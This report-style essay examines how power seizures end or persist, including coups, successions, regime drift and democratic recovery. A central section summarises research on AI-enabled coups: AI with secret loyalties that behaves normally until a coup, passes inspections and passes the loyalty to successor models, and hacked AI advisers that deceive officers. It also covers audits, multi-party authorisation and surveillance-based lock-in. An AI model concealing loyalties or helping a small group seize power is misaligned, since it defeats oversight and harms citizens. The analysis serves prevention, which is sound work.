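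### When the ruler dies

Dictatorships seldom collapse when the dictator dies. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, in *When Dictators Die* (2016), examined 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived the death in 92 per cent of cases. The people around the dictator usually wanted to keep what they had and could see that fighting over the succession would endanger it.

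Those 79 rulers were also unusually secure, since weaker ones had lost office before illness or old age could kill them, so their deaths show what happens to well-established regimes. A regime can survive its ruler's death and still change its policies greatly, as happened after Stalin and Mao.

An heir makes a peaceful succession more likely but can be a threat to the ruler. An adult heir benefits if the ruler dies early, and courtiers may start to obey him before he takes power. If the ruler names no heir, his allies have to fear a struggle over the succession and may prefer to start it while they are strong. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell argue in *Delivering Stability* (2014) that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eased this dilemma. A son is usually young enough to wait, and everyone knows years in advance who will succeed.

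Kokkonen and Sundell compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer of them in states with primogeniture than in states where nobles elected the king or brothers inherited. By 1801 every surviving monarchy in their data had adopted primogeniture. States that were already stable may have found it easier to adopt, so the comparison probably overstates its effect somewhat.

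Sudden deaths can have larger consequences. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compares leaders killed in assassination attempts since 1875 with leaders who survived them, because luck often decides whether an assassin kills his target. A transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect on institutions.

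Even with an increase of 13 points, most autocracies stay in place. South Korea's intelligence chief shot dead the dictator Park Chung-hee in October 1979, and by the following summer General Chun Doo-hwan had taken control and crushed an uprising in Gwangju. South Koreans did not freely elect a president until 1987.

Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks to humanity, has estimated that ending ageing through medicine would lengthen the average dictator's rule only a little, because most dictators lose power in other ways before old age would kill them. His estimate addresses the fear that dictatorships would become permanent if rulers no longer died of old age. The increase is small when a ruler is much more likely to lose power in other ways than to die of old age. For example, if his yearly chance of losing power in other ways is 0.08 and his yearly chance of dying of old age is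 0.02, his rule lasts 1/0.10, or 10 years, on average. Without ageing, it lasts 1/0.08, or 12.5 years.

If a ruler has already reduced the other dangers to 0.01 a year, ending ageing lengthens his expected rule from 33 years to 100. It would therefore have made little difference to past dictators, but would make a great difference to a ruler whom AI had protected from everyone else.

### Whether a coup restores what a coup took away

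Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that about a quarter of successful coups led to a competitive election within five years before the Cold War ended in 1991, compared with nearly three quarters afterwards. They attribute the increase to Western donors, who began to make aid depend on elections, and note that the governments most dependent on that aid held elections soonest.

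*Are coups good for democracy?* (2016), by George Derpanopoulos, Erica Frantz, Barbara Geddes and Joseph Wright, examines what kind of regime follows a coup against an autocracy. Some of these coups led to democracy, but more produced a new autocracy, and state violence against citizens tended to increase.

The two results differ partly because the studies measure different outcomes. Marinov and Goemans count it as an improvement when a general holds an election and wins it, while Derpanopoulos and colleagues may count him as the founder of another autocracy. Regime type is the better test of whether a seizure has been undone.

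Recent coups also suggest that Western pressure has weakened. The officers who took over Mali in 2020 and 2021 promised elections, missed their deadline and turned to Russia for military help. In July 2025 Mali's transitional parliament gave the junta's leader, Assimi Goïta, a renewable five-year term without an election. In Gabon, Brice Oligui Nguema led a coup in 2023 and won the presidential election of April 2025 with more than 90 per cent of the vote.

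### When the territory divides

A ruling group can also split by dividing its territory. When Alexander the Great died in 323 BC, his heirs were a half-brother unfit to govern and an unborn son. His generals made both kings in name and divided the provinces among themselves. Over the next four decades they fought one another repeatedly, and both kings were murdered. The empire broke up, but most of the conquered peoples were no freer. Ptolemy, one of the generals, and his descendants ruled Egypt for almost three centuries.

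The Soviet Union's break-up in 1991 had much more varied results. It fully reversed a seizure of power in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940. All three regained their independence, became democracies and later joined the European Union. In Turkmenistan, the break-up mostly replaced rule from Moscow with rule by the local Communist leader, Saparmurat Niyazov, who made himself president for life. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Tajikistan had a civil war.

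The Soviet republics had their own borders, parliaments and administrations before the central government failed, but Libya had few such institutions when Gaddafi fell in 2011. After disputed elections in 2014, rival governments formed in the west and east, and the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar spent more than a year trying to take Tripoli by force. Neither side won, and the national election planned for December 2021 never took place.

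Unlike a palace coup, break-up leaves several rulers instead of one, so people may be able to flee the worst of them, and no single ruler's mistakes or cruelty affect everyone. But break-up requires regional leaders who control soldiers and revenue. A ruler whose weapons and tax systems could be controlled only from the capital could appoint governors who had no means to secede.

### How AI could remove the people who might defect

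Every kind of split described so far depends on people who can refuse, leak or change sides. Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* argues that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize a state. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, far beyond the abilities of 2025 systems. The report identifies three dangers, each of which would stop different people from obstructing the ruler.

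| Danger | Who could have stopped the seizure before | Why they no longer can |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials who receive illegal orders | Machines that obey the leader have replaced them |
| Secret loyalties | Commanders and auditors who think they control the AI | The systems behave normally until the coup |
| Exclusive access to powerful AI | Experts, factory workers and rival politicians | The plotters do not need their help and can outplan them |

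Openly loyal AI could arise without a conspiracy. In one scenario in the report, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. Its engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which should prevail if the two conflict. The president is the lawful commander-in-chief, so his demand for obedience sounds reasonable. Once he has such an army, he can also dismiss the people who helped him, because their work can be done without them. This would end the power-sharing problem, since he would no longer need their support.

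The head of an AI company could order his existing systems to train the next generation to be secretly loyal to him while appearing to serve its users, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If an army later bought weapons designed by those systems, the weapons might have been trained to pass its inspections. *AI-enabled coups* concedes that people can detect today's crude deceptive models and that detection may improve. But an outside auditor is likely to have weaker AI than the company it is checking.

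Exclusive access to the strongest AI systems would matter even if no army had automated its forces. The leaders of an AI project might be the only people able to use these systems, which could find weaknesses in military networks or design and build weapons in secret. A plotter today needs engineers, suppliers and drivers, and any of them could talk. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the plan, a plot with n people stays secret with probability 0.95 to the power of n. That is less than 1 per cent for a hundred people, 36 per cent for twenty and 77 per cent for five. The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation illustrates how much easier a plot is to keep secret when AI replaces most of the people in it.

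AI could also help plotters win the contest over expectations that Singh describes. *AI-enabled coups* describes a hypothetical army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it to tell every officer at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Unlike a radio broadcast, the message could be tailored to each officer's doubts. The plotters would not need a majority of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed in barracks.

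### Who might still turn against the ruler

Several people, such as a president, a general and the head of an AI company, may well use AI to seize power together. If each controls his own capable systems, they face Svolik's problem again, because each could use his systems against the others. AI might make their alliance less stable by helping one of them prepare an attack in secret. It could also help officers who want to defect, if they could use it to count in secret how many others would join them, as strikers might.

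AI might equally make the alliance last. The partners could jointly build a system that monitored all of them and punished anyone who broke the agreement, providing the outside enforcement that ruling groups have lacked. This would work only if each partner trusted that nobody had tampered with the system, but splits would then be rarer than they are under human juntas.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems threaten rulers as well as democracies. *AI-enabled coups* notes that a senior employee, an official or a foreign government could insert one, and a ruler without deep technical knowledge would have to rely on other people or other AI systems to look for it. He might not learn until the countercoup that his AI guards served someone else, or that they had their own goals and served no human. The countercoup would remove him, but his successor would probably have the same army of machines and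 no greater need to consult anyone.

The engineers and suppliers whom the ruler still needs in the early years are a more promising check. They could strike, or they could defect to a rival inside the ruling group and shut systems down to help him. But a ruler can watch and reward fifty engineers far more closely than an army of half a million, and he can have AI systems learn the engineers' jobs while they work.

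### Keeping refusal possible

The safeguards proposed in *AI-enabled coups* are meant to keep it possible for someone to refuse to help with a coup in an automated state. AI developers would train their systems to obey the law and decline to help with coups, and independent auditors would check the systems for secret loyalties. No single person could command enough autonomous weapons to seize the state. Systems would also alert several independent parties if anyone asked them for help with a coup, which would restore some of the risk that a plot leaks.

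A law-following AI would have found it hard to decide whether to obey President Yoon's martial law orders. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or a similar emergency, and Yoon claimed to be acting under it. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to rule on his impeachment, but an AI system sent to the National Assembly would have had only minutes to judge whether its orders were legal. A system that obeyed every order that might be legal would have cleared the building, but one that refused whenever it had doubts might also refuse to defend the country, and the army using it would soon demand a more obedient version.

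The colonel who held up the helicopters asked for a clear mission and delayed until he got one, which he could do without settling the constitutional question. Designers could build military AI to pause and request confirmation in the same way when it receives an unusual order against a legislature, a court or a crowd. *AI-enabled coups* tentatively suggests a stricter rule, under which autonomous weapons would never fire on citizens at home and only human soldiers would deal with a domestic revolt. It warns that this rule could have dangerous exceptions and would need testing in many scenarios.

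Multi-party authorisation lets people refuse an order to use automated weapons. In one arrangement, large groups of weapons would act only if several senior officials approved, and a judge might also be able to veto the order. In another, many junior officers would each command a small group, so a general would still need their cooperation to move an army. The second arrangement leaves more people who could defect and is harder to corrupt, but it loses some of the speed that armies want from automation. Either arrangement fails if the ruler can choose all the officials or officers involved.

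Buying AI systems from several independent providers helps only if no single provider supplies enough force for a coup. Suppose there are three providers, and each one's systems have a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty that plotters could use. If a coup requires the systems of at least two providers, the chance that enough are compromised is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single provider. If the systems of any one provider are enough, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, so the state would be safer with a single provider.

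The calculation also assumes that the providers fail independently. If all three used the same company's AI to design their weapons, one hidden loyalty could reach every system, and the chance would return to about 10 per cent. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that the design tools also come from different AI projects. For the same reason, it advises against merging AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

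A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards. The report answers that some, such as the terms on which companies sell AI to governments, cannot be changed without another party's consent, and that many would-be plotters act only if an easy opportunity appears. Both points are reasonable for a working democracy but much weaker after a seizure, when the ruler can threaten the companies and rewrite the law that the AI systems obey. A system trained to follow whatever the current law requires would then enforce his decrees as faithfully as it had enforced the old constitution, unless its designers had also specified who may change the law and how.

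## Gradual change into another kind of regime

In November 1976 the parliament of the Spanish dictatorship voted by 425 to 59 to make way for an elected one. Nobody had overthrown the government, and the men who proposed the law had made their careers under Francisco Franco, who had died a year earlier. Transitions like this have led to accountable government more often than coups or uprisings. But small lawful steps can also take a country away from accountable government, and AI might let them take it much further away than they have so far.

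### How rules change without a break

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, start from the fact that no rule covers every case and that people often apply rules they did not write. Anyone who dislikes a rule can therefore exploit differences between its text and how it is enforced. The method they are likely to use depends on whether defenders of the old rule can veto changes and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it.

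| Type | What happens | Where it is most likely | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Weak vetoes, little discretion | Markets in China gradually took over from state planning |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones and change how they work | Strong vetoes, little discretion | Britain added appointed life members to the hereditary House of Lords in 1958 |
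| Drift | The rule stays, but changed surroundings alter its effect | Strong vetoes, much discretion | Japan's ruling party kept the old electoral districts while voters moved to the cities |
| Conversion | The rule stays, but people use it for a new purpose | Weak vetoes, much discretion | American officials and courts turned a weak job-discrimination law of 1964 into a strong one |

In this report, regime drift can involve any of the four, as long as there is no break in who governs. Mahoney and Thelen use "drift" only for the third.

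Drift in their narrow sense is particularly hard to block. A veto can stop a proposal, but a rule can lose its effect as circumstances change, without anyone proposing anything, so its defenders have to act to keep it working. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of monarchies, which repeatedly failed to do this as parliaments grew stronger. Many kings kept a long list of formal powers that they could no longer use.

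### Five dictatorships that changed from within

| Country | First opening | First competitive national election | Ruling group lost power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1975, Franco died | 1977 | 1982 |
| Taiwan | 1986, the government tolerated an opposition party | 1992, for the whole legislature | 2000 |
| Mexico | 1977, small parties gained reserved seats | 1997, under an independent election authority | 2000 |
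| Soviet Union | 1956, Khrushchev denounced Stalin | 1989, partly competitive | 1991 |
| China | 1978, market reforms began | None | Still governs |

Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969. As king, Juan Carlos appointed Adolfo Suárez, who had run Franco's political movement, as prime minister. Suárez drafted his reform as another of the dictatorship's Fundamental Laws, so generals and deputies could accept it without breaking their oaths. This was conversion, since he used the regime's own procedure to end it. Suárez's party, which included both men of the old regime and moderate opponents, won the free election of 1977 and governed for five more years.

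Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, the PRI, opened its system by layering. In 1976 its presidential candidate had no registered opponent, which embarrassed a government that called itself democratic. The next year the party set aside a hundred seats in the lower house for parties that could not win districts. Later reforms created an election authority and then made it independent. The PRI could tolerate each concession, but after twenty years of them it lost its majority in the lower house, and three years later it lost the presidency.

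The Kuomintang had ruled Taiwan under martial law since 1949. When its opponents illegally founded a party in 1986, President Chiang Ching-kuo did not suppress it, and he lifted martial law the following year. The Kuomintang won the first direct presidential election in 1996, lost the next one, and returned to office in 2008.

The Soviet Union and China changed a great deal without changing who could govern. Stalin's successors ended the mass killings and emptied most of the camps, but kept one-party rule. According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders also chose to keep the economic system at every opportunity from 1930 to 1985, making only occasional cosmetic reforms. Mikhail Gorbachev then allowed partly competitive elections, and in 1990 the party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power.

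China did something closer to the reverse, and its history shows that a regime that has drifted away from personal rule can drift back. After Mao's death Deng Xiaoping opened the economy, and a new constitution in 1982 limited the president to two terms. Power passed from one leader to the next roughly on schedule in 2002 and 2012. Xi Jinping ended the term limit in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. The limits on personal rule had lasted more than thirty years, during which no leader had been both willing and strong enough to remove them.

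### Mistakes and deliberate concessions

Political scientists disagree about how often rulers who open their systems mean to give up power. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), Daniel Treisman examined democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice explains at most a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to keep power and accidentally weakened their hold on it. Some called an election and lost, some began a limited reform that ran out of control, and some promoted a man who turned out to be a democrat. In Costa Rica, annulling the 1948 election results set off a civil war, after which the country quickly became more democratic (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, *When Autocratization is Reversed*, 2024).

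Dan Slater and Joseph Wong make nearly the opposite case for parts of East Asia in *The Strength to Concede* (2013). A ruling party with a good economic record and an organisation in every district can expect to win free elections, so holding them is less of a risk. The best time to do so is soon after its power has peaked, when a bad election result or the loss of a foreign ally shows that its position will worsen if it waits. A party that waits until the crisis has arrived has much less to bargain with. Taiwan fits this argument well, because the Kuomintang accepted democracy and at first stayed in office.

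The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Slater and Wong's cases can belong to the third of cases that Treisman classifies as deliberate. Many of the cases he attributes to mistakes also ended in lost wars or uprisings, which this report counts under other routes. The coding is often debatable too. Franco made a mistake in picking Juan Carlos, but Suárez acted deliberately, so the classification of Spain depends on whose intentions count.

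These explanations suggest different effects of AI. If rulers mostly lose power through errors, accurate polling and capable advisers would keep more of them in office, at least if they listened. If strong parties hold elections when they expect to win, better forecasts might make some of them more willing to do so. But a ruler who governed through machines would need no party, and so would lack the organisation that makes losing absolute power tolerable. Slater's work on Indonesia, as summarised by Mahoney and Thelen, describes a similar problem without AI. Suharto concentrated power by balancing his supporters against one another, which weakened the organisations that might have saved his regime.

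### Successors who stop believing

Bryan Caplan expects totalitarian regimes to soften mainly because their founders die. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) asks whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. The core of his answer appeared in Econlib (2005). He argues that a regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders is willing to maintain it. While freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind. What they learn demoralises them, and eventually someone takes over who is no longer prepared to do what the system requires. Caplan therefore most fears movement towards world government, which would remove the outside comparison, and technology that solves the problem of succession.

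His main cases are the Soviet Union and China, where killing fell sharply after Stalin and Mao. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* suggests a further reason. A dictator who fights his way to the top gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so whoever is left to succeed him is milder. North Korea might be an exception because its rulers could choose and train their sons to succeed them.

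However, succession alone explains little. The Soviet system survived changes of leader in 1953, 1964, 1982 and 1984 before Gorbachev took over. Cuba, Vietnam and North Korea have each passed power on at least twice and kept one-party rule, and most regimes outlive a ruler who dies in office. Exposure to richer societies is not enough either. Vietnam has kept one-party rule while trading widely, and Cuba has kept it with a large exile community a short flight away. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with their own regime. Their finding is about ordinary viewers and Caplan's argument is about future leaders, but it is a reason not to assume that people who see a freer society will want the same freedom.

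A weaker version of the argument fits better. Suppose each succession has a one-in-ten chance of producing a leader who dismantles the system. The chance of a regime getting through n successions is then 0.9^n, or 66 per cent for four and 48 per cent for seven. If leaders last fifteen years on average, seven successions take about a century. On these invented figures, we would expect a regime to go through several successions unchanged and eventually produce a leader like Gorbachev. Isolation would lower the one-in-ten figure, and a ruler who never had to be replaced would avoid the risk entirely.

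Caplan himself gives a blunter account of the Soviet collapse in Econlib (2010), arguing that Gorbachev's generation were "wimps" and that Stalin in Gorbachev's place would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power. Nobody can test that claim, and it seems at odds with *The totalitarian threat*, which holds that only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to retain power. Leonid Brezhnev dropped most of the terror and ruled securely for eighteen years. Perhaps brutality in general mattered less than whether the leader would order troops to fire once the regime itself was in danger.

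### How often countries recover, and for how long

Countries that slide towards autocracy often turn back. Nord and colleagues call this a democratic turnaround or, in later versions of their work, a U-turn. They count a slide as reversed if a substantial improvement begins within five years of its end and is a reaction to it, for example because opponents organised to remove the government. They found 98 such episodes between 1900 and 2022. On average, a country turned around about five years after the decline began.

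| Declines counted | Period | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2024 working paper | 1900–2022 | 48% |
| All, revised figures | 1900–2023 | 52% |
| All, revised figures | Last 30 years | 73% |
| Only those that began in a democracy | 1900–2023 | 46% |
| Only those that began in a democracy | Last 30 years | 42% |

The revised total, 102 of 198 episodes, comes from slides by Nord (2025), and Jezebel's *Study* quotes the 73 per cent from the abstract of the published article. The last two rows come from a brief by the V-Dem Institute, which says that this form of resilience is becoming more common, but its figures for democracies do not clearly show that. Much of the recent rise in recoveries must come from countries that were already autocracies, became worse, and then returned to roughly where they had been.

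Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) make this objection in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*. They note that in 36 of the 68 recoveries to about the earlier level, the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end. They also find that before 1994, about 82 per cent of countries that got back to democracy kept their new level for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

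The article reports 21 recoveries after 1994 and gives the two lasting ones as 10.5 per cent, but two out of 21 is 9.5 per cent. Five of the 21 ended only in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Without those five, the share is two in 16, or 12.5 per cent, which is still very low. The test is also strict, because a country fails it by losing more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting from the end of the recovery, which tends to be a high point. But the same test applied before 1994, so its strictness cannot explain the fall in the share that lasted unless later recoveries were closer to the threshold.

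Nord and colleagues have shown that a slide into autocracy is often temporary, and Bianchi and colleagues have shown that the recovery is usually temporary too. A country that alternates between governments that dismantle checks on their power and governments that restore some of them has neither lasting lock-in nor a secure democracy. Kaufman (2025) adds that counts of collapsed democracies miss a much larger number of declines that stop short of collapse.

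*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries as autocratising at the end of 2025 and 18 as democratising, compared with 12 and 27 in 2005. Ten of the 18 are U-turns, meaning that they had recently become less democratic, while 20 of the 44 had recently become more democratic before sliding back. Mexico, now under a different party from the PRI, is among the 44, and the report has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2024.

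### What a new government can undo

Recoveries fail partly because the previous government's appointees stay behind. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to restrain the office, but many of the institutions he wanted to reform were still full of his predecessor's loyalists. The winners also have their own reasons to keep the powers they inherit. In 2018, Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with the former president he had succeeded. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema's government began by decriminalising criticism of the president and has since kept opposition parties from organising, according to Bianchi and colleagues.

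Poland shows what damage a government can and cannot repair by lawful means. The Law and Justice party, in office from 2015, refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal and seated its own instead. It also took control of public broadcasting. Donald Tusk's coalition won the October 2023 election and, within a week of taking office, used company law to replace the heads of the public broadcasters. The European Union soon released money it had withheld over rule-of-law concerns.

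Passing laws was harder, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto them and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override him. Duda and the Tribunal itself resisted two bills to overhaul the Tribunal. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won the election to succeed Duda, so the risk of a veto remained. Even so, IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* reports that V-Dem counts Poland among the countries still democratising.

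Tusk's haste over broadcasting drew complaints that he was bending the law to restore it. Bianchi and colleagues describe the general dilemma. If a new government follows every procedure, the old appointees have time to block it. If it breaks the rules to remove them, it weakens the respect for law it is trying to rebuild and sets an example for the next government.

Hungary had further to come back, having fallen by 0.45 since 2009 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1. That is the largest decline in the 2026 report that did not follow a recent democratisation. V-Dem's figures end before the April 2026 election, but the limits on repair were in place well before the vote. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to write a new constitution in 2011, and made many other laws changeable only by the same majority. A successor with 100 of the 199 seats can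 pass a budget and replace ministers, but needs 133 to rewrite the constitution or the protected laws.

An electoral system that gives the largest party extra seats can also help the opposition. In 2010 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament with about 53 per cent of the vote, and an opponent that beat it by a clear margin could benefit in the same way. Such a majority could change almost any law, but it would find it harder to deal with what Fidesz's allies own, including hundreds of media outlets that they pooled in a private foundation in 2018. By the five-year test of Bianchi and colleagues, no recovery beginning in 2026 could count as lasting before 2031.

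### Elections that no longer decide anything

In Poland and Hungary, people who wanted to stop the drift could still vote against the government. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In the drift she described, people could still vote, but their votes would hardly matter.

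In Hadshar's scenario, the process begins with a few AI companies, their suppliers and the governments that host them. Their AI systems do the work of millions of employees, so these organisations understand events better than everyone else and make better deals. They compete by shaping public opinion and buying off opponents, and robot armies are not central. Inside each organisation, loyal AI systems replace staff, and control passes to a small group at the top.

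Politics in a country like the United States then goes on much as before. Small groups within the parties pick candidates with the help of AI systems that favour people the technology companies like. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete over what the state will hand out, and the most generous wins. Voters are getting richer and see little to complain about. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

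In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this is mostly drift in the narrow sense. The election laws stay the same but lose their effect because their surroundings have changed. Elected legislatures would go through what monarchies went through as parliaments rose. The difficulty with vetoes applies here too. A court can strike down a law that abolishes elections, but in this scenario nobody proposes such a law.

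Qureshi objected that people who had campaigned for decades to win political rights would not give them up. Hadshar agreed that the vote would probably survive in the United States, but her scenario does not require anyone to take it away. A harder objection is that almost everybody would lose, including many who are now powerful, so a very large majority would have reason to stop it. She accepts that AI tools might help such a majority to coordinate. But she worries that people who rely on AI to follow fast-moving events may not notice in time, and that they will have lost the ability to strike by then.

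Hadshar offers the scenario as an illustration, without giving a probability. It depends on AI taking over nearly all human work, and she says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at the level it had reached when she spoke. Parts of the scenario have precedents. Rulers of oil states have long paid their citizens well and consulted them little, but no established democracy has become an oligarchy in this way while keeping its elections intact. The scenario is also a borderline case of an illegitimate seizure, because perhaps nobody breaks a rule. By the test suggested for Turkey, it would become an illegitimate seizure when voters, courts and the legislature could no longer enforce the limits on those who actually govern.

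She favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems and building tools that help people make sense of events. Some safeguards could backfire. Audits for secret loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but they would also prevent a well-meaning company from adding a way to switch off systems that a president was misusing.

### Why a missing date helps the ruler

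When Yoon declared martial law in Seoul, lawmakers knew within minutes what had happened and where to go. In a gradual seizure of power, no single event makes this so clear. *Keeping the Democratic Façade* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2018) calls present-day autocratisation a game of deception. In an article that Re: Russia cites, Lindberg observes that the current wave is moving much more slowly than those of the twentieth century.

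Suppose a citizen values the freedoms at stake at 50, and the government removes them in ten steps worth 5 each. Joining a movement that is sure to stop all further steps would cost her 20, and the movement cannot bring back what has already gone. If the government took everything at once, she would resist. Faced with the first step alone, she should resist only if

5 + 45q > 20,

where q is her estimate of the chance that the other nine steps will follow. So q has to be above one third. After five steps it has to be above three quarters, because less remains to be saved. After six, even certainty is not enough. Her evidence that the steps form a pattern grows with each one, but the evidence she needs grows too, and she may never have enough of it in time.

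Other citizens have different suspicions and different things to lose by acting. Some would be ready to act at the second step and others only at the fifth, by which time the first group may have given up or lost their jobs. Each might have joined a large crowd, but they never all expect one on the same day.

Even specialists identify a decline late. In *Episodes of regime transformation*, the source of V-Dem's list of episodes, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues count a decline only once a country has lost at least 0.1 in total on the electoral democracy index. A country losing 0.02 a year would therefore enter the list in the fifth year, with a starting date that nobody could have confirmed at the time. The case for acting is hardest to prove early, yet Carolina Plescia, a political scientist in Vienna, said in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026* that acting early is very important because damaged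 institutions are much harder to restore.

Elections partly solve this problem, because everyone knows the date in advance. The recoveries in Brazil, Poland and Zambia all began with an election. An accident can also help. V-Dem dates the breakdown of Serbia's democracy to 2014. Several waves of protest came and went over the next decade, but the largest movement began only in 2024, after the roof of a newly renovated railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed people.

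Opponents can also agree on a signal beforehand. Parties, unions and courts could announce that they will treat a particular act, such as ignoring a supreme court ruling or postponing an election, as the start of a seizure, whatever reason the government gives. This would work poorly against Hadshar's oligarchs, who would not need to ignore rulings or postpone elections. Opponents would have to measure whether elected bodies still have any effect, for instance by counting how often a legislature forces the largest AI companies to do something they had opposed. If the count stayed at zero for several years, that would be a reason to act even if every election had taken place on time.

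## Whether AI could keep a ruler's goals in force indefinitely

Spain's dictatorship ended partly because Franco's successors did not share his goals. A ruler who left his orders with AI systems, which need not age or retire, might prevent such a change in goals. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people set up institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years.

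### Storing goals, pursuing them and stopping interference

The argument that AI could keep a ruler's goals in force indefinitely requires that he can store them without loss, that AI systems will pursue them faithfully, and that nobody can disrupt those systems.

Written laws outlast a ruler, but after his death nobody can ask him what he would have wanted in a case he didn't foresee. With AGI, he could leave behind a mind that answers such questions, perhaps an AI system that had discussed thousands of borderline cases with him or, if the technology arrives, a digital copy of his brain. Officials could start it up centuries later and ask it about a new case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

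Getting AI systems to pursue the stored goals is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler would need to solve only an easier version of it, because systems with roughly human-level abilities would be enough. He could check them with slow, expensive methods, because he could forbid everyone else to run cheaper, less reliable systems. Small errors might not matter either, since a system could block every serious attempt to build a forbidden weapon without sharing his view of every borderline case. But a ruler can forbid rival systems only once he is dominant. While he is fighting for control, he may have to use whatever systems help him win, including ones he has had no time to check.

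The last step assumes a ruler or institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. (How a state might gain it is discussed under removal by foreign states.) Such an institution could keep copies of everything it needed around the world, so that only a global catastrophe could destroy it. Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster permanently ends human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance over a million years is 63 per cent. AI systems with a power supply that did not depend on sunlight should survive most such disasters.

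People are a more immediate threat, and AI systems could watch them. By the authors' rough estimate, renting as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. A full-time AI watcher for each of eight billion people would then have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so ten years later the watchers might cost anywhere from all of world output to about 2 per cent of it. The authors think a dominant institution could manage with far less surveillance, provided it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space. Their main doubt is about hacking, which might do more damage in a world with one centre of power.

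| Claim | How confident the authors are |
|---|---|
| People could store complex goals without loss | The case seems solid |
| AI systems could pursue them without drifting | Less certain, but more likely than not |
| A dominant institution could suppress disruption | The case seems solid, alien civilisations aside |
| A society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years | Especially confident |
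| A society could stay stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, alien civilisations aside, and at least 20 per cent |

These are judgements about what people could build if they had AGI and tried hard enough. The paper makes no comparable claim that anyone will do so. Perhaps almost nobody would set up an institution whose goal they could not later change. But stability might take much less effort than the paper describes if ageing had ended, all major technologies already existed and AI was easy to align.

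### Copies that fail separately and copies that fail together

Engineers protect data by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if two or three copies fail, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03 per cent. With five copies the figure is about 0.001 per cent. The same method works for calculations, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. To keep the error rate constant over w operations, the hardware has to grow only in proportion to log w, so even enormous computations stay affordable.

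It is fair to assume that faults are independent when a cosmic ray flips one bit in one machine, but this is a poor assumption for mistakes in judgement. Identical AI systems that receive the same misleading argument will tend to make the same mistake, and so vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a fault that affects every copy at once.

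| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority, independent faults only | With a 0.1% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Having more than five copies vote adds almost no protection. If the institution runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of a shared fault each year, its chance of avoiding one for a thousand years is 37 per cent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below one in a million.

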